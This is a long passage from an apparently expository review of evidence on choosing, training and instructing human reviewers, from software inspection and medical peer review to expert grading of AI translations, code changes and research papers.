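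A test with 20 defects gives two-thirds of the gain that a perfect test would. Tripling it to 60 defects adds 2.2 points, and doubling that to 120 adds only 0.9.

Testing more people can be more efficient than using a longer test. Hiring the top tenth of a large pool with a 20-defect test gains 11.7 points, more than hiring the top quarter with a 60-defect test. It also requires less reading in total, because each hire takes ten short tests instead of four that are three times as long. But the company must be able to attract that many candidates. If it has only four candidates for one job, the best will score on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected gain with 20 defects falls to 6.9 points.

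These calculations assume that the defects are equally hard and independent. Defects that almost everyone finds or almost everyone misses do little to tell candidates apart. If everyone finds 8 of a test's 20 defects, only the other 12 can distinguish candidates. Similarly, if five related defects depend on understanding how refunds work, a candidate who misreads the refund rule may miss all five, so they provide little more information than one would. An employer can reduce both problems by trying the test on current staff, replacing defects that nearly everyone finds or misses, and spreading the rest across different parts of the document.

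### Why to test people twice

If the company retests the top quarter on a new document, their average score will probably fall from about 69 percent to about 58 or 59 percent. They are as good as before, but their first scores included some good luck that will not repeat. A manager who does not expect this drop may wrongly conclude that they have become careless or that the second document is harder.

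A second test also shows whether someone's skill carries over to other material, which a longer test on the same document can't do. The evidence that it does is encouraging but limited. Pairs of developers at Bosch performed consistently across two pieces of code in two of three runs. The employer should therefore choose a second document that differs from the first in the ways that real assignments will differ.

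Retesting everyone would double the cost, so the company could retest only the half who scored higher. It should then choose people by their combined score, because the first scores are still informative. But to estimate how many defects the people it hires will find, the company needs results it didn't use to choose them. It could get these by scoring their first real assignments, or by giving them one more test after they start.

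### When nobody has an answer key

For some work, nobody can list the defects with confidence. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) considers how to identify experts in such fields, where there is often no independent standard because people consult experts for lack of one. It recommends the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS, which measures whether a person distinguishes between different cases and gives the same answer when the same case comes up again:

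CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a person's average ratings of different cases. Inconsistency is the average variance between repeated ratings of the same case. A good judge should have a high ratio of discrimination to inconsistency. Both measures are necessary, because someone who rates everything 50 out of 100 is perfectly consistent but tells the employer nothing about how the cases differ.

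Suppose three reviewers each rate three specifications from 0 to 100 for how risky it would be to build from them. A few weeks later, the reviewers rate the same specifications again without seeing their earlier ratings.

| | Specification 1 | Specification 2 | Specification 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 78, 82 | 48, 52 | 18, 22 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |
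| Reviewer B | 70, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 30 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer C | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |

The index correctly shows that B's ratings are of little use, since they change more from one occasion to the next than from one specification to another. But A and C get the same excellent score while disagreeing completely about which specification is riskiest. The index can't distinguish an accurate reviewer from one who is consistently wrong. C, for example, may be rating specifications by their length, which is easy to do consistently.

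In reanalyses of three earlier studies, the index correctly distinguished groups of auditors with different levels of expertise and revealed subtle differences between specialities among agricultural judges. These results show that consistent discrimination often accompanies expertise, but not that it is enough to identify an expert in a new field.

In the third reanalysis, of personnel selection, irrelevant attributes were more informative than relevant ones. An employer could use this idea to test a reviewer by changing an irrelevant detail of a specification, such as the font or the author's name, and checking whether the reviewer's rating changes. C's rating would stay the same if only the font changed, but would probably rise if ten pages of harmless background were added.

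CWS also suits ratings better than searches for defects. A reviewer who reads the same document twice will remember some of the defects, so agreement between the two lists may reflect memory rather than skill. Even if a document's defects are unknown, an employer can usually plant several known ones and score candidates on those. If that is impossible, a low CWS is a good reason to reject a candidate, but a high one only justifies checking some of that person's judgments in detail.

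## Training reviewers and fitting instructions to their skill

An organisation that must use its existing reviewers can try to train them. Practice seems to help most. In a Vienna experiment, students found about 23 percentage points more of the defects in their second session than in their first, although part of that gain probably came from knowing the system better. Short training raised the detection rates of medical journal reviewers by about 10 points, but the advantage shrank over the following months. Students who watched a colleague review a document did no better overall. Wong and Wilson found no benefit from training, but few of their students had received any.

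Carver designed a classroom experiment to test the plausible idea that novices need detailed instructions, while experts do better when they choose their own approach. The experiment showed no benefit of detailed instructions for novices and had too few experts to test the claim about them.

### Learning by watching

Students in experiments often use a new reading technique almost as soon as they hear about it, so researchers measure them while they are still learning it. In *Observational Studies to Accelerate Process Experience in Classroom Studies*, Carver, Shull and Basili tested whether students would do better if they first watched someone else use the technique.

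Twenty-six graduate students worked in 13 pairs. One member of each pair read a specification from the user's perspective, while the other took notes and checked that the reader followed the steps. They then swapped roles for a different specification. About half the pairs started with the specification for the parking garage, which had 32 seeded defects, and the rest with the one for the system that bundles loans for resale, which had 18. Beforehand, the students had an hour's lecture on the technique, and each pair practised for 45 minutes with a researcher.

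The table shows the average detection rates, which Carver also reports in his dissertation. "More experienced" students had written or reviewed requirements in industry.

| | Garage, read first | Garage, read after watching | Loans, read first | Loans, read after watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 23.5% | 10.3% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| More experienced | 9.8% | 11.8% | 18.5% | 11.1% |

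Across both documents, students who had watched a colleague found 15.7 percent of the defects, and students who had not watched one found 15.8 percent. The only statistically significant difference was the gain from 12.5 to 31.5 percent among less experienced students who read the loan specification.

That gain is not good evidence that watching works, because it compares three students with four others. The three students who found 31.5 percent came from the same pairs as the three who found 23.5 percent in the first round. The other four pairs found less in both rounds, 12.5 percent and then 10.3 percent, so some pairs may have contained better reviewers.

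Carver and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people learn from watching an effective inspection of a familiar kind of system. This explains the results of the less experienced students equally well, but not those of the more experienced. Among the more experienced students, those who watched colleagues find 18.5 percent of the defects later found 11.8 percent themselves, while those who watched colleagues find 9.8 percent later found 11.1 percent.

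Eleven of the 13 pairs wrote that watching had helped, and none wrote that it had hurt. Their opinions were therefore a poor guide to how much the training had helped. Developers' opinions of the reading techniques at Bosch were similarly unreliable.

Carver proposed from these results, in his dissertation, that watching does not help. In the paper, he and his colleagues proposed that it might help under better conditions, for example if people watched several inspections, watched an expert, or had something more active to do. Watching an expert seems the most promising, since the students had watched someone as new to the technique as they were.

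### Learning by practice

Practice produced a much clearer gain. In *Early Software Product Improvement with Sequential Inspection Sessions*, Winkler, Thurnher and Biffl had 104 graduate students use usage-based reading to look for 56 seeded defects in a taxi management system. They randomly divided the students into two groups. One read the complex central part of the system before the simpler taxi part, and the other read them in the opposite order.

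| | Read in first session | Read in second session |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, central part | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| Detection rate, taxi part | 51.0% | 74.6% |
| Defects per hour, central part | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Defects per hour, taxi part | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| False positives as a share of reports, central part | 63.3% | 55.7% |
| False positives as a share of reports, taxi part | 36.9% | 41.7% |

Each row compares different students, but a difference in ability between the two groups would not have changed the average of the two gains, about 23 points. It would have raised the gain on one part and lowered it by the same amount on the other.

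However, students may have learned how the taxi system worked as well as how to review. The two parts they reviewed belonged to the same system, so by the second session everyone knew something about what it was supposed to do. Winkler and colleagues define learning as improvement within a similar application domain, and their results support learning in that sense. The gain should be smaller for reviewers who move to a different domain, such as from taxis to insurance.

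The students also did not clearly improve at rejecting false alarms, since the share of false positives fell for the central part but rose for the taxi part. Even in the second session, more than half the defects they reported in the central part were not real.

Winkler and colleagues found that the more highly qualified students improved least, and suggested that these students might already have had their own approach. The results also became much more alike, with the standard deviation of detection rates on the central part falling from 17.2 points in the first session to 5.5 in the second. This could mean that practice mainly helps weaker reviewers catch up.

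But a spread of 5.5 points is surprisingly small. If all 30 defects in the central part had been equally hard to find, chance alone would have produced a spread of about 9 points. The spread could be smaller if nearly everyone found the same easy defects and missed the same hard ones, or if students shared answers between sessions, which the researchers tried to prevent. The fall in the spread is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the less skilled reviewers caught up.

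Winkler and colleagues also concluded that students who began with the simpler part were more successful. But over both sessions, each group found an average of about 30 of the 56 defects, so an organisation has little reason to prefer either order. The researchers ran only two sessions, so it is unclear how long the gain lasts or how much a third session would add.

### A day's training for journal reviewers

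The best evidence on how long the effects of training last comes from medical journals, whose reviewers look for flaws in research papers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a randomized trial with about 600 *BMJ* reviewers. They disguised three published papers about clinical trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each.

All the reviewers read the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what the journal's editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial. A second group received a self-teaching package by post, with exercises and a CD-ROM based on the same workshop. The control group received no training. The researchers sent out the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

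| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, the workshop raised the detection rate by about 9 percentage points and the package by about 11. On the third, the advantages were about 5 and 7 points, and neither was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the first paper and for multiple comparisons. They concluded that short training has only a slight effect.

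The trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so the narrower gap isn't evidence that people forget what they learn. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. They may have learned from reviewing two flawed papers, or the third paper's errors may have been easier for someone without training to notice.

Some of the advantage probably lasted. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomized trials, combines the two trained groups and reports that they found an average of 3.25 errors, against 2.7 for untrained reviewers. These figures closely match the results for the third paper. The difference of 0.55 errors, or about 6 percentage points, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.90 errors, though Cochrane had low confidence in the estimate.

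The trial may overstate or understate the benefit of training. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed. Schroter and colleagues thought that people who had not opened the training package might have been especially likely to drop out, which would make the package look more effective than it was. But some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. If trained reviewers reached that point sooner, they would have listed fewer errors than they could have found.

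*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, gives some support to the second possibility. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejecting a paper had identified this error, compared with less than 40 percent of the others. One error of that kind can be enough to reject a trial, so an editor who needs only a verdict may not care about the other eight errors, but one who wants the authors to repair the paper will.

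Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. Among reviewers with the package, 92 percent recommended rejecting the second paper and 91 percent the third, against 76 and 74 percent of the control group. These were better verdicts, since all the papers deserved rejection. But the researchers did not include a sound paper, and training that only made people harsher would have produced the same result. A company testing its own training should therefore include some documents with few defects.

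The trial also shows why a control group is important. Across all groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. The untrained group found an average of only 2.13 in the second paper, which was probably harder. If the researchers had trained everyone and compared scores before and after, they would have seen a gain of about half an error and missed nearly half of the benefit.

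Longer training might help more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people who choose years of such training may have been more careful readers to begin with. Still, one day of training probably can't teach someone everything a statistician looks for.

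### Whether novices need more detail

Instructions can leave much of the method to the reviewer or set out each step. For example, a brief guide for the tester's role might tell the reviewer to write test cases by any familiar method and then answer some questions, while a detailed one would explain how to write the test cases.

Carver proposed that inexperienced reviewers need detailed instructions and that experienced ones do better without the detail. The idea came from the four Brazilian replications of the NASA experiments. In the two with inexperienced students, brief perspective-based instructions led to a detection rate 2 points higher than a checklist did. In the two with more experienced people, detailed perspective-based instructions led to a rate about 4 points lower than the checklist did.

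These results suggest that detailed instructions may get in an expert's way, but the effect of detail can't be separated from that of experience, because only experienced people received the detailed version and only inexperienced students received the brief one. The results also give no sign that novices need detail, since novices with the brief version did slightly better than novices with a checklist.

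To separate the two factors, an experiment needs four groups, one of experienced people and one of inexperienced people for each version. Carver planned his 2002 classroom experiment this way. Everyone read the parking garage specification as a tester. The detailed version taught category partition testing, in which a tester lists the features of the input that could matter, divides each into distinct cases, and combines the cases into tests. Like equivalence partitioning, it should lead a careful tester to the missing case in the refund rule.

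About a third of the class had more than a year of industry testing experience. They were too few to divide, so Carver gave all of them the brief version.

| | All students | Without two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, brief instructions | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| Experienced, detailed instructions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Inexperienced, brief instructions | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| Inexperienced, detailed instructions | 20.6% | 20.6% |

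Inexperienced students did slightly worse with the detailed instructions, by 5.9 points, or by 1.2 without the outliers. The assignment should, if anything, have favoured the detailed version, because Carver gave it to the students already taking a course on testing. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that detail helps novices. It did not test whether detail hinders experts, because no expert used the detailed version.

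Carver tried to fill the empty group with results from earlier studies. Experienced testers in a 1997 class at Maryland used another detailed procedure and found 27.1 percent of the defects in the same specification. People in two of the Brazilian studies used the same procedure and found 17.7 and 8.7 percent. Results with that one procedure differed by as much as 18 percentage points between groups, so comparisons across studies can't isolate the effect of detail in the instructions.

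Some students objected that the specification was too simple for a technique to matter, saying they would have found most of the same defects without one. Carver accepted this and limited his hypotheses to documents "of sufficient complexity". But the students missed about three-quarters of the defects, so a good technique had plenty left to find. A better explanation may be that building test cases left the students with less attention for noticing problems. Carver had worried about this in earlier studies, and also proposed that too much detail hurts everyone.

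He advises practitioners to match the level of detail in the instructions to each reviewer's experience. This is sensible to try, but his experiment does not support it.

Part of the difficulty is that such experiments need a lot of people. Carver's claim concerns an interaction, which means that the effect of detail depends on experience. To measure it, a researcher calculates the gain from detail among novices and subtracts the gain among experts. With *n* people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the result is:

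2 × 15 ÷ √*n*

A study needs about 71 people in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two techniques. It needs about 71 people in each group, or more than 280 in total, for the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. A study of a single class is therefore unlikely to show how much detail novices and experts need.

### Cooper's model of skill and guidance

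Cooper objected that designers of reading techniques generally ignore differences between reviewers, although guidance that helps one person may affect another differently. His 2010 model predicts how cost-effective an inspection will be from the reviewer's experience, the reading technique and cognitive support (help with understanding the software).

The model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones that lead to it. To detect a defect, a reviewer has to find the relevant places in the software and understand them. Experience and guidance affect the chances of doing so. A missed defect may cause a failure in testing or use, and someone then has to investigate and repair it. Cooper counts the cost of that work, the time reviewers spend searching, and the cost of providing some kinds of guidance. The equations were too complex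 to solve directly, so he used simulation to compare inspection strategies.

A simpler, invented example shows why skill affects the result. Suppose a document has 20 defects, each defect found saves five hours of later work, and detailed guidance adds two hours to the reading.

| | Detection rate without guidance | Detection rate with guidance | Hours saved by extra finds | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
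| Novice | 20% | 35% | 15 | 13 |
| Expert | 50% | 52% | 2 | 0 |

The guidance is clearly worthwhile for the novice and makes no difference for the expert. If it distracted the expert enough to lower the detection rate to 47 percent, the company would lose five hours by requiring it. Guidance for the novice halves the gap between the two reviewers from six defects to three, but the unguided expert still finds more, with ten defects.

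The answer depends entirely on the detection rates, and this dependence is the main limitation of Cooper's approach. A model can show what follows from assumptions about how guidance affects different people, but someone has to measure those effects.

Cooper designed an experiment to provide some of that evidence. He measured whether previous exposure to a type of defect and having a checklist affected how likely reviewers were to detect each defect in short pieces of code, and how long they took. Exposure to a type of defect is a much narrower measure than years in a job, and it fits his view that expertise varies with the kind of defect. Based on his studies as a whole, he recommends active guidance, which directs the reviewer's work, only under specific conditions.

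### Instructions as a substitute for expertise

If written instructions could replace expertise, an organisation could give them to ordinary reviewers and save the cost of finding better ones. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) compared the two at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica*. Two clinical reviewers read every paper, and the study randomly assigned each paper to one of four groups. In one group, a statistical expert also read the paper. In another, the clinical reviewers received a letter suggesting a checklist. The third group had both, and the fourth had neither.

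Two evaluators who did not know which group each paper was in scored the papers before and after revision on 36 items, for a total of 36 to 180 points. In the main analysis of 115 papers, adding a statistician improved scores by 5.5 points more than the usual process did. Suggesting a checklist added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

When there was no statistician, the checklist made almost no difference, and papers improved by 4.5 or 4.7 points depending on whether it was used. When there was a statistician, papers improved by 9.1 points without the checklist and 11.3 with it. This interaction was not significant, but its direction is the opposite of what we would expect if the checklist made up for missing expertise.

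The comparison somewhat favored the statistician over the checklist. The statistician was a third reader, so some of the gain may have come from having another person read the paper. The clinical reviewers were only advised to use the checklist, and nobody asked whether they had. Cobo and colleagues therefore give good evidence that sending reviewers a checklist does not replace an expert, but little evidence about a technique that reviewers are taught and required to use.

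A narrower task produced the opposite result. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study of 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each completed an online training module, then used a structured tool to check one paper for nine problems, such as a main outcome that differed from the one planned. On average, they judged 6.39 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review.

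Novices with structured help can apparently outperform the usual process when someone can specify exactly what to check. But ordinary peer reviewers have a broader job and may have spent their time on whether the study's conclusions made sense. The result does not show that novices with the tool would find problems outside the nine areas.

These studies suggest that instructions replace expertise for checks that can be defined in advance, such as looking for a missing case at a numerical limit. Instructions are harder to write for checks such as whether a refund policy will cause trouble for the company's accountants. An organisation could give the first kind of check to less experienced people with detailed instructions, and keep its experts for the second.

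### Passing on what good reviewers do

Instructions might also spread the habits of good reviewers, such as comparing related diagrams, if someone can write those habits down and other people can follow them.

In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who taught themselves from a package did at least as well as those who spent a day with editors, which gives some reason for optimism about written instruction. But the package included five exercises, not just a list of tips, and 86 percent of the recipients who reviewed the second paper reported completing all five.

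A good reviewer could also teach these habits in person. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, noted that earlier training had been brief and general. They randomly assigned some new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to discuss each of their first three reviews with a highly rated senior colleague. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pools results on mentoring at that journal with results on feedback and other training, and reports no overall effect on review quality. Results varied considerably between trials, and quality ratings measure defect-finding less directly than planted errors do. Still, mentoring by an expert does not seem to guarantee that a novice will learn to review like an expert.

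People may read differently even when they are given clear steps. Cooper asked ten people, half of them professionals, to follow one example of someone using an audio player through 193 numbered lines of code. They had to think aloud while listing, in order, the lines the computer would execute. Usage-based reading requires this kind of tracing, although the participants were not looking for defects.

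Their lists included between 33 and 85 percent of the correct lines. Cooper also recorded which parts of the code and diagram each person mentioned. Of these parts, 39 percent were mentioned by only one person and 1 percent by all ten. Seven people initially followed a call to a general version of a method when the diagram specified a specialised one, and five of them later corrected the mistake.

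None of the participants started in exactly the right place. One reason may have been the phrase "command-line based" in the instructions. Cooper meant it to describe how users controlled the player, but some participants may have thought they should also trace how the program started up. An expert who writes instructions may not notice such an ambiguity, but will probably discover it by watching a few people try to follow them.

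## Who judges long AI work, and by what procedure

Studies of machine translation have compared evaluators of different skill levels as well as different evaluation procedures. Using professionals instead of crowd workers or students changed the results more than switching procedures did, although students did much better with a simpler procedure. The evidence on longer AI work is weaker. Recent studies of business documents, program code and research papers used only experts and gave them all the same procedure, so they can't show how much expertise or procedure matters.

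### Crowd workers and professional translators

Judging a translation is much like inspecting a document, because the evaluator compares a text with its source and looks for errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had evaluators read human and machine translations of news articles, from English into German and from Chinese into English. Each article had ten translations. People produced three of the ten German versions and two of the ten English ones.

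Crowd workers and professional translators rated the overall quality of the same passages from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals highlighted up to five errors in each passage and labelled each by type and severity. Most major errors added five points and most minor ones added one, so a lower score is better in this scheme. The table shows the range of average scores.

| | Crowd workers' rating | Professionals' rating | Professionals' error points |
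|---|---|---|---|
| Into German, by people | 5.04 to 5.31 | 4.32 to 5.16 | 0.75 to 1.41 |
| Into German, by machines | 4.85 to 5.11 | 3.32 to 3.95 | 2.02 to 2.99 |
| Into English, by people | 5.03 to 5.09 | 4.29 to 4.34 | 3.43 to 3.62 |
| Into English, by machines | 4.83 to 5.11 | 3.89 to 4.03 | 5.03 to 5.85 |

Professionals scored every human translator above every machine with either procedure. The crowd workers' scores for humans and machines overlapped, and they ranked one of the two humans translating into English seventh out of ten.

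Comparing the two sets of ratings isolates skill fairly well, because both groups rated the same passages on the same scale. The crowd's scores are noisier, since each passage got three professional ratings but one from the crowd, though averaging over 1,418 or 2,000 passages should remove most of that noise. Crowd workers may also have taken less care, so differences between the groups may not reflect skill alone.

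Belonging to the profession made a large difference here, as it did in the Java experiment by McMeekin and colleagues.

Comparing ratings with error points, both from professionals, isolates the effect of procedure, except that different people used each one. Both procedures ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking reveals a larger gap between people and machines, but the two scales have different units, so the gaps can't be compared directly. Dividing the gap between the weakest human translator and the best machine by the range among the machines gives 0.59 with ratings and 0.63 with error points for German, and 1.9 and 1.7 for English. Error marking therefore did not clearly separate people from machines any better than rating did, though it did produce a list of errors that someone could correct.

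The procedures agreed much less about individual passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means they put about three-quarters of pairs of passages in the same order. Someone checking a single AI report is in a similar position to an evaluator judging one passage, without hundreds of judgments to average out the disagreements.

The professionals who marked errors also differed in strictness. For translations into English, the strictest of the six gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50, although all had been trained and had similar workloads. That gap is more than three times the gap between the best and worst machines. Some of it may be because the six read different selections of documents. An organisation comparing two AI systems should still have the same people judge both, as Freitag and colleagues recommend.

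No crowd workers marked errors, so the study can't show whether a more detailed procedure would have made up for their lack of skill.

### Students with a simpler procedure

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) tested less skilled evaluators with several procedures. Four students, one for each language pair, marked errors in translated literary paragraphs and rated each paragraph from 0 to 6. They also read four or five versions of a paragraph side by side and chose the best and the worst. Four professional translators rated a sample of the paragraphs. The table shows how often each group preferred the published human translation to those of the leading machine systems.

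| | Students, marking errors | Students, rating | Students, choosing best and worst | Professionals, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 60% | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| English to German | 35% | 60% | 87% | 83% |
| English to Chinese | 46% | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| Average of these three | 47% | 48% | 78% | 94% |
| German to Chinese | 30% | 25% | 95% | Not tested |

On the same rating scale, professionals preferred the human translation 46 percentage points more often than students did. But students preferred it about 30 points more often when they chose the best and worst versions instead of rating them. We would expect the opposite if novices needed more detailed instructions.

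The same students used all three procedures, so comparing the results isolates the effect of procedure reasonably well. However, a rating scale allows ties, which counted against the human translation, while the other procedure forced students to pick a single winner. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the scoring.

The comparison between students and professionals is a weaker test of skill. It has only one student and one or two professionals for each language pair, so an unusual individual could change the result. The professionals also judged few paragraphs. The 83 percent for English to German, for example, is probably five out of six.

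Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the published human translation was better. This is plausible for published literature, but they therefore measured whether evaluators preferred human work, not whether they found known defects. Choosing the best version requires several versions of the same work and produces no list of errors, so it is more useful for selecting an AI system than for checking a report before someone relies on it.

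In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and AI translations of the openings of 15 recent novels, through both immersive reading and close reading. They tended to favour the human versions, but the preference was statistically significant only in close reading. This is weak evidence that close reading reveals differences people otherwise miss, because a result can be significant with one procedure and not with another even when the true effects are similar.

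*Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) cites problems with calibrating overall scores that get worse as texts get longer, and its 13 hired translators marked errors and chose between versions instead. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), however, professionals evaluated more than a million translated words by marking errors and giving an overall score out of 100, and both measures favoured the same way of having an AI revise its drafts. This comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two procedures, because the same evaluators used both and the errors they marked may have influenced their overall scores.

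### What agreement between graders shows

Much of the AI work that organisations want checked takes longer to produce than a translated paragraph. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from tasks in 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents and sales forecasts. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the relevant occupation graded the AI models by comparing a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

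The graders agreed 71 percent of the time by OpenAI's measure. A grader's score is 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂:

Agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two graders who tossed a coin would agree 50 percent of the time. If they chose at random among the two preferences and a tie, their agreement would average 56 percent, because a tie counts as half agreement with either preference. The actual graders did better than chance but still disagreed often.

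Agreement of 71 percent implies that each grader is right about 82 percent of the time, if every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties and graders make mistakes independently. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three graders would be right about 92 percent of the time. But the true accuracy could be lower, because graders may agree on a wrong answer when they all make the same mistake, such as overlooking a false figure in a well-designed spreadsheet.

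All the graders were experts and all compared work in the same way, so we can't tell from the 71 percent figure how much skill or procedure matters. The figure does suggest that relying on one expert's preference is risky, even after that expert has spent an hour on the work.

HealthBench, a 2025 collection of AI answers to health questions, has enough grades to separate some sources of disagreement. Physicians decided whether each answer met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians and divided the variance into three parts:

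| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician was grading | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they were applying | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4 percent measures only how much the physicians differed in average leniency, so it doesn't show that the choice of grader hardly matters. Suppose one physician judges every answer correctly and passes 77 percent of them, while another passes 77 percent at random. Their skill is completely different, but this adds nothing to the 2.4 percent because their average grades are the same. The model instead includes the difference in "everything else", along with the difficulty of individual cases and each physician's inconsistency.

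The analysis doesn't isolate the effect of skill or procedure. The share for criteria doesn't measure the effect of procedure because some criteria are easier to satisfy than others, and the physicians all made the same kind of yes-or-no decision.

The odds that graders disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. The odds did not rise when medicine had no settled answer. An organisation might therefore reduce disagreement by giving graders the full background to a task, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variance.

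### Expert review of code and research

Experts can also find problems that automatic tests miss. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI systems. The changes attempted to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, an automatically scored test of AI-written code. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

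After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests were not good enough to accept. Some were untidy or ignored the project's standards, while others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

To make this adjustment, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent, for example, became 50 percent.

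The 68 percent is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. An acceptance rate of 34 percent would be adjusted to 62 percent if the true figure were 55 percent, and to 42 percent if the true figure were 81 percent. The adjustment also assumes that the maintainers' strictness lowered the acceptance rates of AI and human changes by the same proportion.

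Many of the disagreements about human code seem to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers judged these changes to be, on average, about 90 percent of the way to acceptable. METR therefore tried a lower standard, counting a change as successful if it was more than 80 percent of the way there. The AI systems still scored only roughly half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

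METR compared human review with automatic tests, so its result does not isolate the effect of the reviewers' skill or procedure. The changes were also short, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, so the result may not apply to long AI work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied much longer work. They took the central question from each of two unpublished research papers and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one AI paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

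Using the original authors as reviewers solved a problem with ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. NeurIPS also does not expect reviewers to verify every line. People who have spent months on the same question are much better placed to recognise a weak answer.

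But these reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They also co-authored the study that reported the rejections. The faults they described, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, are serious enough that bias probably doesn't explain the verdicts. Still, nobody compared these experts with ordinary reviewers or gave them a different procedure, so the result doesn't show how much their expertise or their procedure contributed.

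### How OpenAI and METR chose their experts

For GDPval, OpenAI required applicants to have at least four years' experience in the occupation and a strong résumé with evidence of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10 percent of applicants contributed tasks to the full set, and the experts averaged 14 years of experience.

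These requirements probably screen out people without relevant knowledge. But among people who already know the work, extra years and qualifications don't predict reviewing skill well. The quiz could be a better measure of that skill if it resembled a work-sample test, but it would reveal much less if it covered the project's rules.

To choose reviewers for the tasks that experts had written, OpenAI's researchers first read all the tasks themselves, then trained the experts who consistently wrote good ones. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and mentored others. Performance on the project is better evidence of ability than a résumé, but writing a good task takes different skills from finding errors in an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues describe these promotions for task reviewers, while the people who graded the AI models' work included additional experts.

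METR emailed four maintainers to recruit them, choosing people who were already responsible for the projects whose code they would review. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Hourly pay gives reviewers no reason to rush, and the bonus encourages them to explain their decisions well. But peers can only reward what they notice, so a bonus based on known defects would give reviewers a more direct reason to look for subtle ones.

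### What carries over from software inspection

The studies of AI output support the lessons from software inspection that evaluators following the same procedure can differ a great deal and that an expert's verdict cannot be assumed correct. The professional translators differed in strictness, and the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human code that their projects had once accepted. An organisation therefore has as much reason to measure how well people check AI work as how well they review software.

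Having reviewers read separately and then meet also transfers easily to AI work. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), at least two specialists marked the errors in each of 60 AI translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, then met to settle every disagreement. The study doesn't isolate the effect of skill or procedure, because all the translations went through the same process. It also doesn't show whether the meetings dropped real errors that only one specialist had marked, as Porter and Votta's meetings did.

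Other features of AI work may weaken the comparison with inspection.

Readers may trust an AI's claims because the writing is good. In the translation data for German, the machines had 3.3 times as many error points as human translators for accuracy, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency, so a reader who judged mainly by fluency would have underestimated how much worse the machines were. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowd workers accepted subtle errors more readily than professionals did.

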